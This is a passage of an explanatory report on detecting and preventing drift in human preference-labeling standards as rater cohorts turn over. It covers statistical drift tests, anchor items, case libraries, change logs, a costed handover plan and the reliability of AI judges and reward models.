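The left side is the log odds that student $n$ gets score $k$ instead of the score below it. $B_n$ is the student's ability, $D_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$, $C_j$ is rater $j$'s usual severity, and $F_k$ is the difficulty of reaching score $k$. $I_{jt}$, the rater-by-time term, measures how much more severe rater $j$ is in period $t$ than in the first period.

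General severity cancels out when a rater compares two answers, so the version for preference labels has to measure a leaning toward some feature. For bluntness, it could be

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{blunt})}{P(\text{soft})} = \theta_i - \alpha_j - \gamma_{jt}$$

where $\theta_i$ is how strongly pair $i$ favors the blunt answer, $\alpha_j$ is rater $j$'s initial leaning toward soft answers, and $\gamma_{jt}$ is the change in that leaning by period $t$. On a pair with $\theta_i = 0.85$, a rater with no leaning picks the blunt answer 70% of the time. If that rater's $\gamma$ rises to 0.4, the rate falls to 61%.

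The average $\gamma$ among stayers measures their drift, while comparing the $\alpha$ of newcomers and leavers shows the effect of replacement, as in the decomposition described earlier. The model also corrects for newcomers getting easier pairs. But it works only if some pairs appear in both periods. If all the pairs change and every rater may have changed too, no calculation can separate the change in raters from the change in pairs.

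Estimates for individual raters are imprecise. If each rater judges 20 anchors per period, the standard error of one rater's $\gamma$ is about 0.65, which is larger than the shift in the example. The standard error of the average $\gamma$ across 25 stayers is about 0.13. A lab can therefore use the model to measure a group's drift reasonably well, but it would be unfair to discipline one rater on the basis of 20 anchors.

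### Clustered labels and repeated tests

The tests above assume that each label is independent, but someone who likes soft answers will tend to choose them on every pair. If each rater contributes $m$ labels and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 20 raters judging 20 pairs each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so 400 labels provide only as much information as 205 independent ones. The $z$ for separate samples falls from 1.7 to 1.2. If the same factor applies to the flips, their $z$ falls from 2.7 to 1.9, just below the usual threshold. Spreading the work over 100 raters with four pairs each would cut the factor to 1.15, so it is better to divide the anchors among many raters.

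Wong and colleagues suggest estimating margins of error with a block bootstrap, which resamples related labels together. A lab can use raters as the blocks by drawing raters at random, allowing repeats, and including all of each drawn rater's labels. It then recalculates the difference between the cohorts and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the margin of error. The method doesn't work well with only a few raters per cohort.

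Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If the standard hasn't moved, a lab that runs one independent test a month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the threshold for $z$ from 1.96 to about 2.9 brings that chance back to 5%, but makes real drift harder to detect.

NAEP accepted more false alarms. NCES's *t statistics*, last updated in 2009, describes a test that divides the average difference between old and new scores by its standard error. If the result was outside −1.5 to 1.5, scorers had to stop until their trainer and supervisor agreed on a response, usually discussing examples or retraining. NCES estimated that about 15% of differences would fail this test when they should have passed. That rate is reasonable if a false alarm leads to an afternoon's discussion. A lab could use a low threshold for calling such a discussion and a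 much higher one for discarding labels or replacing a vendor.

Whatever the threshold, the lab should compare each batch with the first one as well as the previous one. If the blunt rate falls by half a point a month, no monthly comparison will stand out, but after a year the rate will be six points lower.

### Finding the convention that changed

A significant shift on anchor items doesn't show what raters are doing differently. If the lab has a list of suspects, such as length, bluntness and formatting, it can measure these features in every answer and fit one regression to both cohorts' choices:

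$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \sum_k (\beta_k + \delta_k c)\,[f_k(A) - f_k(B)]$$

Here $f_k$ measures feature $k$, and $c$ is 0 for the old cohort and 1 for the new one. $\beta_k$ is the old cohort's preference for the feature, and $\delta_k$, the cohort interaction, is the change in that preference. If bluntness is the only feature that differs, a fall from 62% to 56% gives a $\beta$ of 0.49 and a $\delta$ of −0.25. The other features are included because blunt answers are usually short, so new raters who like long answers would otherwise appear to dislike bluntness. The cover letter pair can't separate the two explanations, so the anchors also need long blunt answers and short soft ones.

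The lab can have a language model measure the features. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had a model mark which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, then compared its marks with raters' choices. They measured how strongly each trait was linked to those choices by multiplying kappa by the share of pairs in which the trait separates the two answers. They applied this method to MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of 10,000 pairs.

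This comparison of expert and non-expert labels is probably the closest public equivalent to comparing two cohorts on the same items. The preference for verbosity had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert labels, and 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels. If one answer were more verbose in every pair, these figures would mean that experts chose it about 65% of the time and non-experts 68–69%. Across all traits, two sets from the same type of rater never differed by more than 0.02, so the gap between experts and non-experts is larger than the noise. But the margins of error were about ±0.02 with 10,000 pairs and would be about five times as wide with 400, so a lab with a small anchor set could detect only a larger change this way.

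A list of suspected features is useful only if it includes the right one. Zamaraeva and colleagues, for example, compared chosen and rejected answers in preference datasets and found that raters favored answers containing "rather than", but they looked for this phrase because they had already noticed it in papers. Other methods start from the labels and generate descriptions of the features automatically.

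In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes principles that could explain raters' choices. The method groups similar principles, then tests whether a model that follows them reproduces the original labels. A lab could extract principles from the March labels on its anchor pairs and see how well they predict the September labels on the same pairs. If they predict the September labels much worse than they predict March labels held back from the extraction, the standard has probably changed. A second list extracted from the September labels might then suggest how it changed.

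In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. They then train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe each difference using about four of 32 learned features. A language model puts each feature into words, such as "uses emojis". A regression that controls for answer length then shows which features predict raters' choices.

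Across seven datasets, these features predicted choices with an average accuracy score (AUC) of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A trained reward model scored 0.766. Raters' written explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random inactive features. The method also found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI*. It can therefore recover much of what drives the choices, but a good deal remains unexplained.

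Movva and colleagues also estimated separate preferences for individual raters. In one dataset, raters strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs on average, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Running the same regression on cohorts instead of individuals would show which tastes differ between March and September. The lab would have to learn the features from both cohorts' pairs together, because features learned separately may not correspond. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers because the numbers they used are unlikely to capture correctness, so this method would probably not reveal whether raters had stopped checking facts.

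### How anchor items fail

Raters who stay may recognize an anchor after a few batches. Some will take more care with it, as the observers in Taplin and Reid's study did on days when they knew someone was checking. Others will repeat the choice they remember making. If half of the labels on a set of anchors come from memory, a real six-point shift will appear as three points, and the lab will need about four times as many labels to detect it. A large stock of anchors reduces the problem, because no rater has to see the same pair twice unless the lab wants a hidden repeat.

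Anchors can also leak. A rater may ask about a difficult pair in the team's chat room, or a trainer may use it as an example for newcomers. Raters then know the expected choice for that pair but may judge similar pairs differently. To check for leaks, the lab can hold back a reserve of March pairs that have not appeared in any later batch. If September raters match the March labels more often on the regular anchors than on the reserve, the regular anchors are probably no longer a fair test. The lab also needs to keep its training examples separate from its anchors.

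Even a secret anchor becomes less useful as models change. If the March model never ended an answer with a question, September raters might judge every March pair as the March raters did and still disagree with them about answers that end that way. The other answers raters see can also affect how they judge an old pair. Zamaraeva and colleagues note that raters may apply a category more or less readily depending on how common it is in a sample. If most current answers are blunt, a blunt answer from March may seem mild. Putting the anchors in a separate block with a fixed mix of answers would keep the context constant, but would also make the anchors easier to recognize.

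The lab can keep its anchors current by replacing a quarter of them every three months, after raters have judged the old and new ones side by side. After a year none of the originals remain, so the lab has to add up several comparisons to measure the change from the first batch to the latest. One comparison on 400 shared pairs, as in the table of flips, has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Adding up four independent comparisons raises the standard error to about 4.4 points, which is too large to detect a six-point shift reliably. If the lab also keeps a small permanent set of anchors, it can make a direct comparison as well.

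After some large changes, a lab can no longer use old anchors to check whether the standard has moved. NCES has no cross-year reliability figures for its 2008 arts assessment because the scoring procedures had changed. It also has none for its 2011 writing assessment, which was the first that students took on computers. Before a lab introduces a new interface or a major guideline revision, it could avoid such a gap by having its current raters judge the same set of pairs under both the old and new arrangements.

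## Do documents or apprenticeship keep a standard better?

A lab can keep a labeling standard by writing it down or by having experienced raters teach it to newcomers. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods on contract raters. Studies of related work suggest that a collection of decided cases can replace much of this teaching, if raters have to follow the cases and somebody keeps them current. Personal teaching can also pass on habits that nobody has noticed or written down, but only while some of the old team remains.

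### What other organizations have tried

*Knowledge loss induced by organizational member turnover* (Galan, 2023) reviews research on how organizations try to keep what their people know. It distinguishes codification (putting knowledge into documents, databases and procedures) from personalization (passing it on through direct contact). Studies consistently found codification suitable for knowledge that people can already put into words, provided they also got guidance on how to use it. For complex knowledge, there was evidence for workshops and informal learning.

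Studies disagree about which tools reduce knowledge loss. Lin, Chang and Tsai surveyed 191 information systems staff in Taiwan for *The influences of knowledge loss and knowledge retention mechanisms* (2016) and concluded that information systems could reduce it. Daghfous, Belkhodja and Angell studied four manufacturing and service firms for *Understanding and managing knowledge loss* (2013) and warned that relying solely on procedures and databases could make it worse. Both may be right, since a database can help a team whose members also talk to each other. Neither study measured whether newcomers made the same judgments as the people they replaced.

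Galan reports that job shadowing reduced the harm from turnover, while giving people broader jobs or more autonomy did not. The review also mentions a concern that departing employees may not want to share what they know in exit interviews. A rater who is being laid off, for example, has little reason to explain which small errors the team forgives.

In 2005, Haesli and Boxall proposed that the right strategy depends on how an organization staffs itself. The table shows Galan's summary of the possible combinations.

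| | Constant recruitment | Strong efforts to keep people |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Suits high turnover and stable markets, mostly in the short run | Mostly inferior in the long run |
| Personal teaching | Mostly inferior in the long run | Suits low turnover and fast-changing technology |

Neither documents nor personal teaching fully suits contract rating. High turnover favors documents, but new models keep raising questions that no document covers, which favors personal teaching. Some projects seem to have ended up relying on personal teaching despite the turnover, because they settle hard cases in chat rooms and meetings.

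A lab could use both pairings. It could pay a small core of reviewers well enough to stay for years and let them learn from each other, while writing down as much as possible for the larger group that turns over. Haesli and Boxall developed their framework from high-technology manufacturers, so whether it works for raters is an open question. The retail stores described earlier provide some evidence for documentation, since turnover did less harm there if managers enforced procedures.

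### Rules, examples and decided cases

A written standard usually starts with rules, such as "mark down answers that are longer than the question needs." A worked example applies a rule to an actual pair. If the guidelines show the cover letter pair and mark the blunt answer as better, a newcomer learns which answer to prefer but has to guess whether the project wants short answers, blunt answers, or answers that open with a verdict.

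A decided case also records the reason for the choice. For the cover letter, the reason might be that the user asked a yes-or-no question and both faults fit in two sentences. A newcomer can infer from this that the softer answer might have won if the user had asked for general feedback. Reviewers also don't need to agree on a principle before they decide a case. Two people who disagree about whether kindness matters more than brevity may still both prefer the blunt answer here.

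*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a similar argument about training AI models. In one project it describes, the team wrote five possible responses to a case, from a content policy warning to a specific answer with facts. The hope is that a model can extrapolate from what the decided cases have in common, which may be more predictable than interpreting an abstract principle. The theory comes from common law, where judges reason by analogy with earlier cases.

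In the best test of this idea on people, *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) recruited 35 members of three Reddit communities to decide whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 crowd workers to rate the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5. The aim was to match the decisions that the relevant community or group had already made. Some participants worked from written guidelines. For the others, a program found the 15 past cases closest in meaning to the new one, and the participant marked which of them applied. The past decisions in the marked cases then determined the answer, which gave the cases more force than examples usually have. The researchers also ran both procedures with language models in place of people.

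| Group whose decisions the answers had to match | Gain over written rules, people | Gain over written rules, language models |
|---|---|---|
| People who had seen toxic content but not been targets | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
| People who had seen it and been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Reddit's Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit's Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit's AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 (could be chance) | 10.6 (could be chance) |

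Participants who saw the cases also gave a free answer, which didn't have to follow the cases they had marked. In four of the five groups, these free answers were not measurably more accurate than answers from people who had only the rules. So just showing raters examples may achieve little, because they can read the examples and then follow their own taste. In the fifth group, AmItheAsshole, free answers were 20 points more accurate than rules-only answers. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community's tolerance of ambiguous posts may explain its different results, but they didn't test the idea.

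Suppose a user asks whether a eulogy is ready to read out, and the eulogy gives the wrong year of birth. A rater choosing between a blunt answer and a soft one searches the case library and finds five similar choices the team has already made. The team chose the blunt answer for a cover letter and a business plan, and the soft one for a condolence note, a birthday poem and a wedding speech. A rater who marks the last three as relevant has to choose the soft answer. Another rater might mark only the cover letter, because it also contained a factual mistake, and would have to choose the blunt one. They still disagree, but a reviewer can see which past cases each rater considered relevant and add a ruling on which ones apply to the eulogy.

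Chen and Zhang's participants were matching past decisions, so the experiment rewarded consistency with existing practice. A lab trying to prevent drift wants that consistency, but binding cases would preserve bad decisions just as well as good ones.

Precedents would also take time to use. The number of cases needed for the best accuracy varied by group, from about three to ten or more, and results were unreliable with only one or three. Each participant judged ten short posts in a study that took 30–45 minutes. A preference rater would have to read two long answers for every precedent, so ten precedents could easily use up a 15-minute limit. A lab could use precedents only for hard pairs, or show a one-sentence summary of each and let the rater open the full text.

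Raters already produce material for a case library when they dispute a decision. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a non-expert had marked down their work. Managers often discouraged appeals because of the labor involved, and advised workers to raise their average by doing more good work. When a reviewer does settle an appeal, the decision and the reason for it could go into the library so that later raters don't have to argue the same point.

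### Recording what changed on purpose

Decided cases keep an old standard in force, which is a problem when the lab wants a new one. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, tested this at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Twenty expert moderators sorted 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women into four levels of risk. A policy revision then changed the correct label for 10,000 of the posts. The researchers' software classifies a post by finding the 16 most similar decided cases and taking a vote among those that are similar enough.

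After the researchers updated the affected cases, the system's average precision (the share of posts it put in each category that belonged there) fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%. A language model that kept using the old cases did much worse, with its precision on medium-risk posts falling from 64.6% to 47.6%. But editing the library doesn't always prevent a large drop. The average precision of a rival system whose case library could also change fell from 79.5% to 66.0%.

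Lu and colleagues also store a reason with every case. The reasons don't affect the votes but are available for audits. In a labeling project, reviewers could use them to find the cases that depend on a rule the lab has just dropped. The researchers recommend keeping the cases distinct, because near-copies can multiply one labeling mistake. Their moderators worked in five rounds. In each round, a second person labeled a random 10% of the posts without seeing the first label, and the work had to be redone unless agreement exceeded 95%. A 95% threshold would be far too strict for close preference pairs, since even OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on summaries.

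Human raters need to know that a rule has changed and preferably why. Tangermann, in *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, relays accounts of GlobalLogic raters coping with rapidly changing guidelines. One rater had no idea what the work was for, which makes it hard to guess the intention behind a new rule. A fact checker in the union's survey said the instructions were revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work.

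The most sensitive example is the disputed change of April 2025. According to Bansal's article, GlobalLogic's new guidelines let a model repeat a user's slur, while Google denies that its hate speech policy changed. Both accounts could be true, because Google could have kept its policy on what a model may generate while changing how raters score a repeated slur. The new wording could also have clarified what Google had wanted all along.

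A lab can't tell from the labels alone whether its raters drifted or the guideline changed. If it found that they had become more tolerant of slurs between March and May, it might mistake a guideline change for drift and retrain them to apply the old rule. Personal teaching could also revive a rule that the client had dropped, if a veteran who missed the new guideline corrected a newcomer who was applying it properly.

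A dated change log prevents this confusion. Google's change of December 2024, when it told raters to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise, shows what an entry needs. Android Authority quotes the old and new wording. Google's explanation, in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (2024), was that raters would judge only the parts they understood and could still give useful feedback on matters such as formatting. A log entry based on these reports might look like this:

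| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | December 2024 |
| Old rule | Skip the task if you lack critical expertise, for example in coding or math |
| New rule | Do not skip it. Rate the parts you understand and add a note about the rest |
| Reason | Feedback on formatting is useful even from a rater without expertise |
| Effect on old labels | Earlier batches contain fewer specialist prompts rated by non-experts |
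| Still undecided | Which answer to prefer if you understand only half of each |

The reason gives raters some guidance that the rule lacks. Someone who knows that Google wants feedback on formatting can judge the layout of an answer about chemotherapy without pretending to judge the medicine. The last line is just as useful because it shows newcomers that the team has no settled convention yet and that they should ask.

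### Learning beside experienced raters

*Situated Learning* (1991), by the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger, is the best-known account of apprenticeship. Lave and Wenger argued that newcomers learn a trade by doing real but limited parts of it among people who already practice it, which they called legitimate peripheral participation. The work is legitimate because it contributes to what the group produces, and peripheral because the newcomer is not yet responsible for the hardest parts.

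Apprentice tailors in Liberia, one of their examples, learned to make clothes in reverse order. They began with finishing work such as buttons and hems, then learned to sew the pieces together and, later, to cut the cloth. A crooked button is easier to fix than a bad cut, which wastes material. By the time they started cutting, the apprentices had also handled many finished garments and knew what the pieces were for.

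A rater could start with pairs that the guidelines settle, such as one where an answer wrongly approves the cover letter. The rater would then judge close pairs that a veteran also judges, and after that work unsupervised. Eventually the rater would help decide new cases and write down the reasons. The lab could use its current reward model to sort the pairs by difficulty. If the model scores two answers three points apart, experienced raters would probably agree on the winner about 95% of the time. Veterans should still check a sample, because a reward model can give the worse answer a much higher score.

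In paired rating, a newcomer and a veteran separately label the same pairs of answers, then compare their choices. They work separately because a newcomer who sees the veteran's choice first may copy it. They can then focus their discussion on the pairs where they differ. If the veteran chose the blunt answer and says only that the other one "felt padded", the newcomer can ask which sentences the veteran would cut. The team may then be able to write down what had been only the veteran's habit.

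A calibration session does the same with a larger group. Everyone labels a set of pairs in advance, and a reviewer leads a discussion of the disagreements. The reviewer should decide each case by the written standard and earlier rulings, and record the result. Otherwise, the session can turn into a consensus meeting where the most forceful rater gets their way. The study closest to a trial of calibration is the one of paired observers described earlier, in which only the pairs who also learned how well they matched a fixed reference kept improving against it.

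Overlap between old and new staff seems to help in other settings. *Inter- and intra-project knowledge transfer*, a case study of one small or medium-sized company, found that employees who worked on two or more projects at once helped knowledge move between those projects. A rater who works on two projects could do the same for a labeling team, but might also bring a convention from one project that is wrong for the other.

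Replacing raters a few at a time gives each newcomer more of the veterans' attention, but it doesn't help by itself. Suppose a team chooses the blunt answer 70% of the time, untrained people choose it 30% of the time, and the lab replaces 40% of the team.

| How the lab replaces 40% of the team | How far newcomers move toward the team's current standard | Team's final rate |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 60% of the way | 63.6% |
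| All at once | 80% of the way | 66.8% |
| In four equal groups | 80% of the way | 66.4% |

If training is equally good, adding newcomers in four groups preserves the standard slightly less well than adding them all at once, because later groups learn from a team that already includes newcomers who learned only part of it. Staggering helps only if the extra attention makes newcomers learn more of the standard, for example 80% instead of 60%. Later groups avoid the added loss if every group learns from the same decided cases instead of the team's current practice.

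### What gets in the way of teaching

Many vendors barely train their raters, let alone run apprenticeships. The GlobalLogic rater had less than a week of training, and in the union's survey, 36% of respondents considered their training ineffective and only 15% highly effective. 46% said that at least several times a week they got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. About a quarter were not paid for training time. A rater in Ohio said employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it so they don't have to pay for it.

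Veteran raters also have reasons not to teach. Those paid by the task lose income whenever they stop to explain something, and a well-trained newcomer may look like a replacement during layoffs. The lab and vendor could pay for teaching time, but the fear of being replaced is harder to remove while contracts can end without notice.

Most of this work is remote, which limits what newcomers can pick up by watching. *Situated Learning* describes a similar failure in supermarkets, where some apprentice butchers wrapped meat in a separate room and couldn't see the experienced butchers cutting it. A new rater who sees only a queue of tasks is in much the same position. But remote work doesn't rule out contact, and one contractor told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about making friends with colleagues online.

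Secrecy and subcontracting further limit contact between raters. Nondisclosure agreements prevent raters from describing past projects in detail, so those who change vendors may not be able to explain how their old team settled a case. GlobalLogic alone used at least seven staffing subcontractors besides its own employees. Two raters on the same project may have different employers, and those employers may be bidding against each other. A case library owned by the lab can reach raters at different companies more easily than a mentor can, as long as the lab gives every vendor the same version.

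Even willing veterans can pass on mistakes, as some did in the anagram experiment. Newcomers may also copy habits that come from time pressure. In the union's survey, more than 60% of respondents said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the time limits were too short. A newcomer who shadows one of these raters could conclude that the project wants raters to skip long answers. Working with two veterans in turn would expose some of these personal habits. Comparing veterans' choices with the decided cases would expose more, including habits that the whole team shares.

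### A handover for a project that replaces 40% of its raters

Nobody has tested the following plan, which assumes a project with 50 raters, 20 of whom are leaving. Each rater judges 100 pairs a week at 15 minutes per pair and earns $15 an hour, so a label costs $3.75 in wages. Newcomers arrive in four groups of five, three weeks apart, and the last group finishes in week 12.

1. **Before anyone leaves**, five veterans separately judge 200 hard pairs. At least two of them are people who plan to leave. Reviewers turn 100 of the pairs into decided cases with written reasons, and bring the change log up to date. They keep the other 100 secret as an entry test, with the majority's choice as the expected answer.
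2. **In week one**, each newcomer works through the 100 decided cases, choosing an answer before seeing the decision and the reason.
3. **In week two**, each newcomer and a departing veteran separately label the same 100 current pairs, then discuss the ones on which they differ. Only the veteran's labels go into the training data.
4. **In week three**, the newcomer takes the entry test. The veteran stays until the newcomer has passed.
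5. **In the first month after the test**, a remaining veteran labels a random 10% of the newcomer's pairs a second time.

The pass mark has to reflect how often veterans match each other, so five other veterans take the test first. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy, using documents that didn't cover many of the answers. That target may be reasonable for pairs that the guidelines settle, but veterans would also fail it on close pairs. Suppose the five veterans match the majority on 80% of the pairs. With a pass mark of 70 out of 100, fewer than 1% of newcomers as good as the veterans would fail by chance. A newcomer whose true match rate is 60% would pass less than 3% of the time, but one at 65% would pass about 17% of the time. The second labels in step five should catch some of these borderline cases.

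The test pairs also need to be balanced between those where the majority chose the blunt answer and those where it chose the soft one. If the majority chose the blunt answer on 70 of the 100 pairs, someone who always picks the blunt answer would pass. With an even split, that person would score 50 and fail. Reviewers should check whether a newcomer's mistakes lean one way, because someone with 75 matches might have chosen the soft answer in all 25 of the others. Five newcomers are too few to measure a shared leaning precisely, so the lab would have to combine results as more groups arrive. It should keep some spare pairs for newcomers who need a second attempt and in case the test leaks.

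| Item | Labels, or the equivalent in time | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Five veterans judge 200 pairs | 1,000 | $3,750 |
| Five other veterans take the entry test | 500 | $1,875 |
| Reviewers write reasons for 100 cases | 100 | $375 |
| 20 newcomers work through the cases | 2,000 | $7,500 |
| 20 newcomers duplicate veterans' labels | 2,000 | $7,500 |
| Pairs of raters discuss their differences | 400 | $1,500 |
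| 20 newcomers take the entry test | 2,000 | $7,500 |
| Veterans give second labels for a month | 800 | $3,000 |
| Total | 8,800 | $33,000 |

The total is about 3.4% of the project's annual wages for labeling. It is also roughly what the lab would pay to relabel four and a half weeks of the newcomers' work. (The table leaves out vendors' fees and treats reviewers as if they earned raters' wages, so the real cost would be higher.)

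The lab could also use the second labels to set bonuses. In the model by Liu and colleagues, extra checks help more when the bonus rises in proportion to a rater's average score than when it is a fixed amount for passing a threshold. Quadrupling the checks shrinks the gap between the lab's actual and ideal results to about a quarter of its size under the proportional bonus, but to a little under half under the fixed one. Where possible, the score should come from a comparison with decided cases, because a bonus for agreeing with colleagues rewards raters for drifting with the team.

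If the client ends the contract without notice, there will be no overlap in week two, though the 30 remaining veterans could take the departing raters' place. If everyone leaves at once, the lab will have only the cases, the change log, the entry test and its stored labels. It should therefore prepare the written material long before it expects anyone to leave.

Whether the handover is worth $33,000 depends on how much newcomers would have learned without it. Suppose it moves them 80% of the way to the old standard. If they would have moved 60% of the way anyway, the handover keeps the team's rate of choosing the blunt answer only about three points closer to the old rate. If they would have moved only 20% of the way, the difference is nearly ten points. The lab could find out by giving the first five newcomers the project's usual training and having them judge 100 spare test pairs before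 they see any of the decided cases. That would cost less than $2,000 in wages.

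## Can an AI judge hold the standard instead of people?

The handover plan relies on veterans to teach and test newcomers, but the veterans will eventually leave too. A lab could instead store its standard in a model and have it label new answers. If the lab keeps the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), prompt and settings unchanged, it can use the same judge for every later training run. AI judges are cheap and mostly repeatable, but they agree with people only moderately on questions of taste. Replacing a judge with a newer version can also change the verdicts sharply.

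### Storing a standard in weights or in text

A reward model trained on the March labels has learned much of what the March raters did consistently, including conventions nobody wrote down. If those raters usually chose the blunt answer on pairs like the cover letter, a frozen copy of the model will still score similar answers higher in September, even if every rater has left.

The chipmaker NVIDIA has reused a stored standard from one model to train another. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the preference data and much of the training recipe from *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Its reward model is itself a language model, which writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before it scores and ranks them. Both projects also added a bonus for concise answers that meet a quality condition. This bonus puts into the training code a preference similar to one that raters might follow by convention,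 "take the shorter one", and it stays there until someone changes it.

A lab can also give a general-purpose model a written standard. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Claude produces training data based on the constitution, including rankings of possible responses, which can serve the same purpose as preference labels. The constitution includes reasons for its guidance because Anthropic expects models given those reasons to handle new situations better.

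OpenAI similarly uses its Model Spec to test finished models. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe how GPT-5 Thinking grades answers to 596 prompts on a scale from 1 to 7. The grader receives the Model Spec, the conversation and a short rubric describing a compliant answer to that prompt. OpenAI takes the median of five scores and counts 6 or 7 as compliant. Guo and Wolfe found that the rubrics made the grades more accurate, although in theory the Model Spec should be enough on its own.

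A reward model keeps the cohort's unwritten conventions but can't separate them from the raters' mistakes. A judge working from a document doesn't have those conventions, because they were never written down. If the document doesn't settle whether 250 words is too long, the judge still has to choose an answer, and its choice reflects preferences it learned in its own training. OpenAI argues that smarter models won't remove this difficulty, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another.

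### Checklists as rewards

A checklist reward breaks the standard into separate criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $s$ is an AI judge's score for how well the answer meets criterion $c_k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion.

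Suppose an expert writes four criteria for the cover letter. Pointing out the wrong company earns 5 points, pointing out the repetition earns 3, and opening with a verdict and staying under 100 words earn 1 each. The blunt answer gets 10 points and the soft one gets 8. Another expert might replace the length criterion with 2 points for encouragement, and the soft answer would then win 10 to 9. Both checklists are reasonable, so the labels can still change when a different person writes the checklist.

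The people who write checklists also come and go. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a supply chain at Mercor in which some workers write rubrics, others grade them, and others use them to judge answers. One new writer's project stopped two days after she started, and Mercor canceled it a few days later.

Checklists can work well as rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that they clearly beat rewards based on a single overall rating and did at least as well as rewards based on a reference answer. Grading with checklists is also cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on prompts with about seven expert-curated criteria each. Its AI judge graded some 12,800 answers for about $12, or a tenth of a cent each, while the human labels in the handover plan cost $3.75 each. But there is little evidence on whether checklists capture experts'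 standards better than the experts' preference labels do. *JudgmentBench* (2026) points out that few datasets contain both kinds of judgment from the same experts on the same tasks.

### How labs divide the work

No major lab appears to have published the share of its preference labels that comes from people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists preference selection among its crowd workers' tasks and says the later training stages aim for behavior that fits the constitution. Anthropic therefore seems to use both human choices and Claude's own rankings. NVIDIA trained its reward model on human preferences and synthetic safety data. In the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports that OpenAI contractors still rate and critique ChatGPT's answers, including for flattery, and that an internal document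 puts the number of people across such projects at more than ten thousand.

WIRED's account of automation at GlobalLogic, which Pavithran summarizes in *Google mass layoff*, is the clearest report of a contractor moving the rating itself to a model. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* adds the allegation that GlobalLogic had been gradually replacing experienced raters with cheaper ones. If both reports are right, the automated rater might preserve the newer raters' standard more than the experienced raters'. Neither article shows that the system went into use.

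### How closely AI judges match people

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 AI judges with human labels in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons judged by human experts, the AI judges matched the experts 79–85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38–0.51. Ties probably explain part of the gap, because the percentages leave out pairs that the experts called a tie, while kappa appears to include them.

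A kappa of about 0.45 is close to the earlier rough estimate of agreement among OpenAI's own raters. An AI judge could therefore disagree with a typical rater about as often as two raters disagree with each other, though the tasks are too different for a firm comparison. Even with similar agreement, a single judge might choose the soft answer every time on a pair like the cover letter, where people split both ways.

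Judges varied much more on JudgeBench, which tests whether they can identify the objectively better answer in areas such as math and coding, with kappa ranging from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. The best judges are a good replacement for raters when an answer is right or wrong, but a lab can't assume they share its conventions about tone.

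*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) also shows how much an agreement figure can miss. In the study, 12 AI judges scored essays for a Brazilian school exam. Their scores all correlated similarly with human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Averaging several scores from the same judge made the result more stable but no more accurate.

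### Asking the same judge twice

Hosted models don't always repeat their verdicts, even when users fix the version and turn off deliberate randomness. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on the same material. Their flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about 5% overall, but about 40% on comparisons where its verdict ever changed. The likely cause is small rounding differences when cloud servers process many requests together, though Ayyagari did not test this. A lab that runs a frozen reward model on its own machines could probably avoid most of the problem.

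These flips are mostly noise, so they matter much less than a lasting change of standard. All ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the same top group of models, whatever the size of the group.

A consistent judge can still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated its verdicts almost perfectly but favored answers in one position, which won about 62% of the time instead of the expected 50%. A lab can reduce this bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders.

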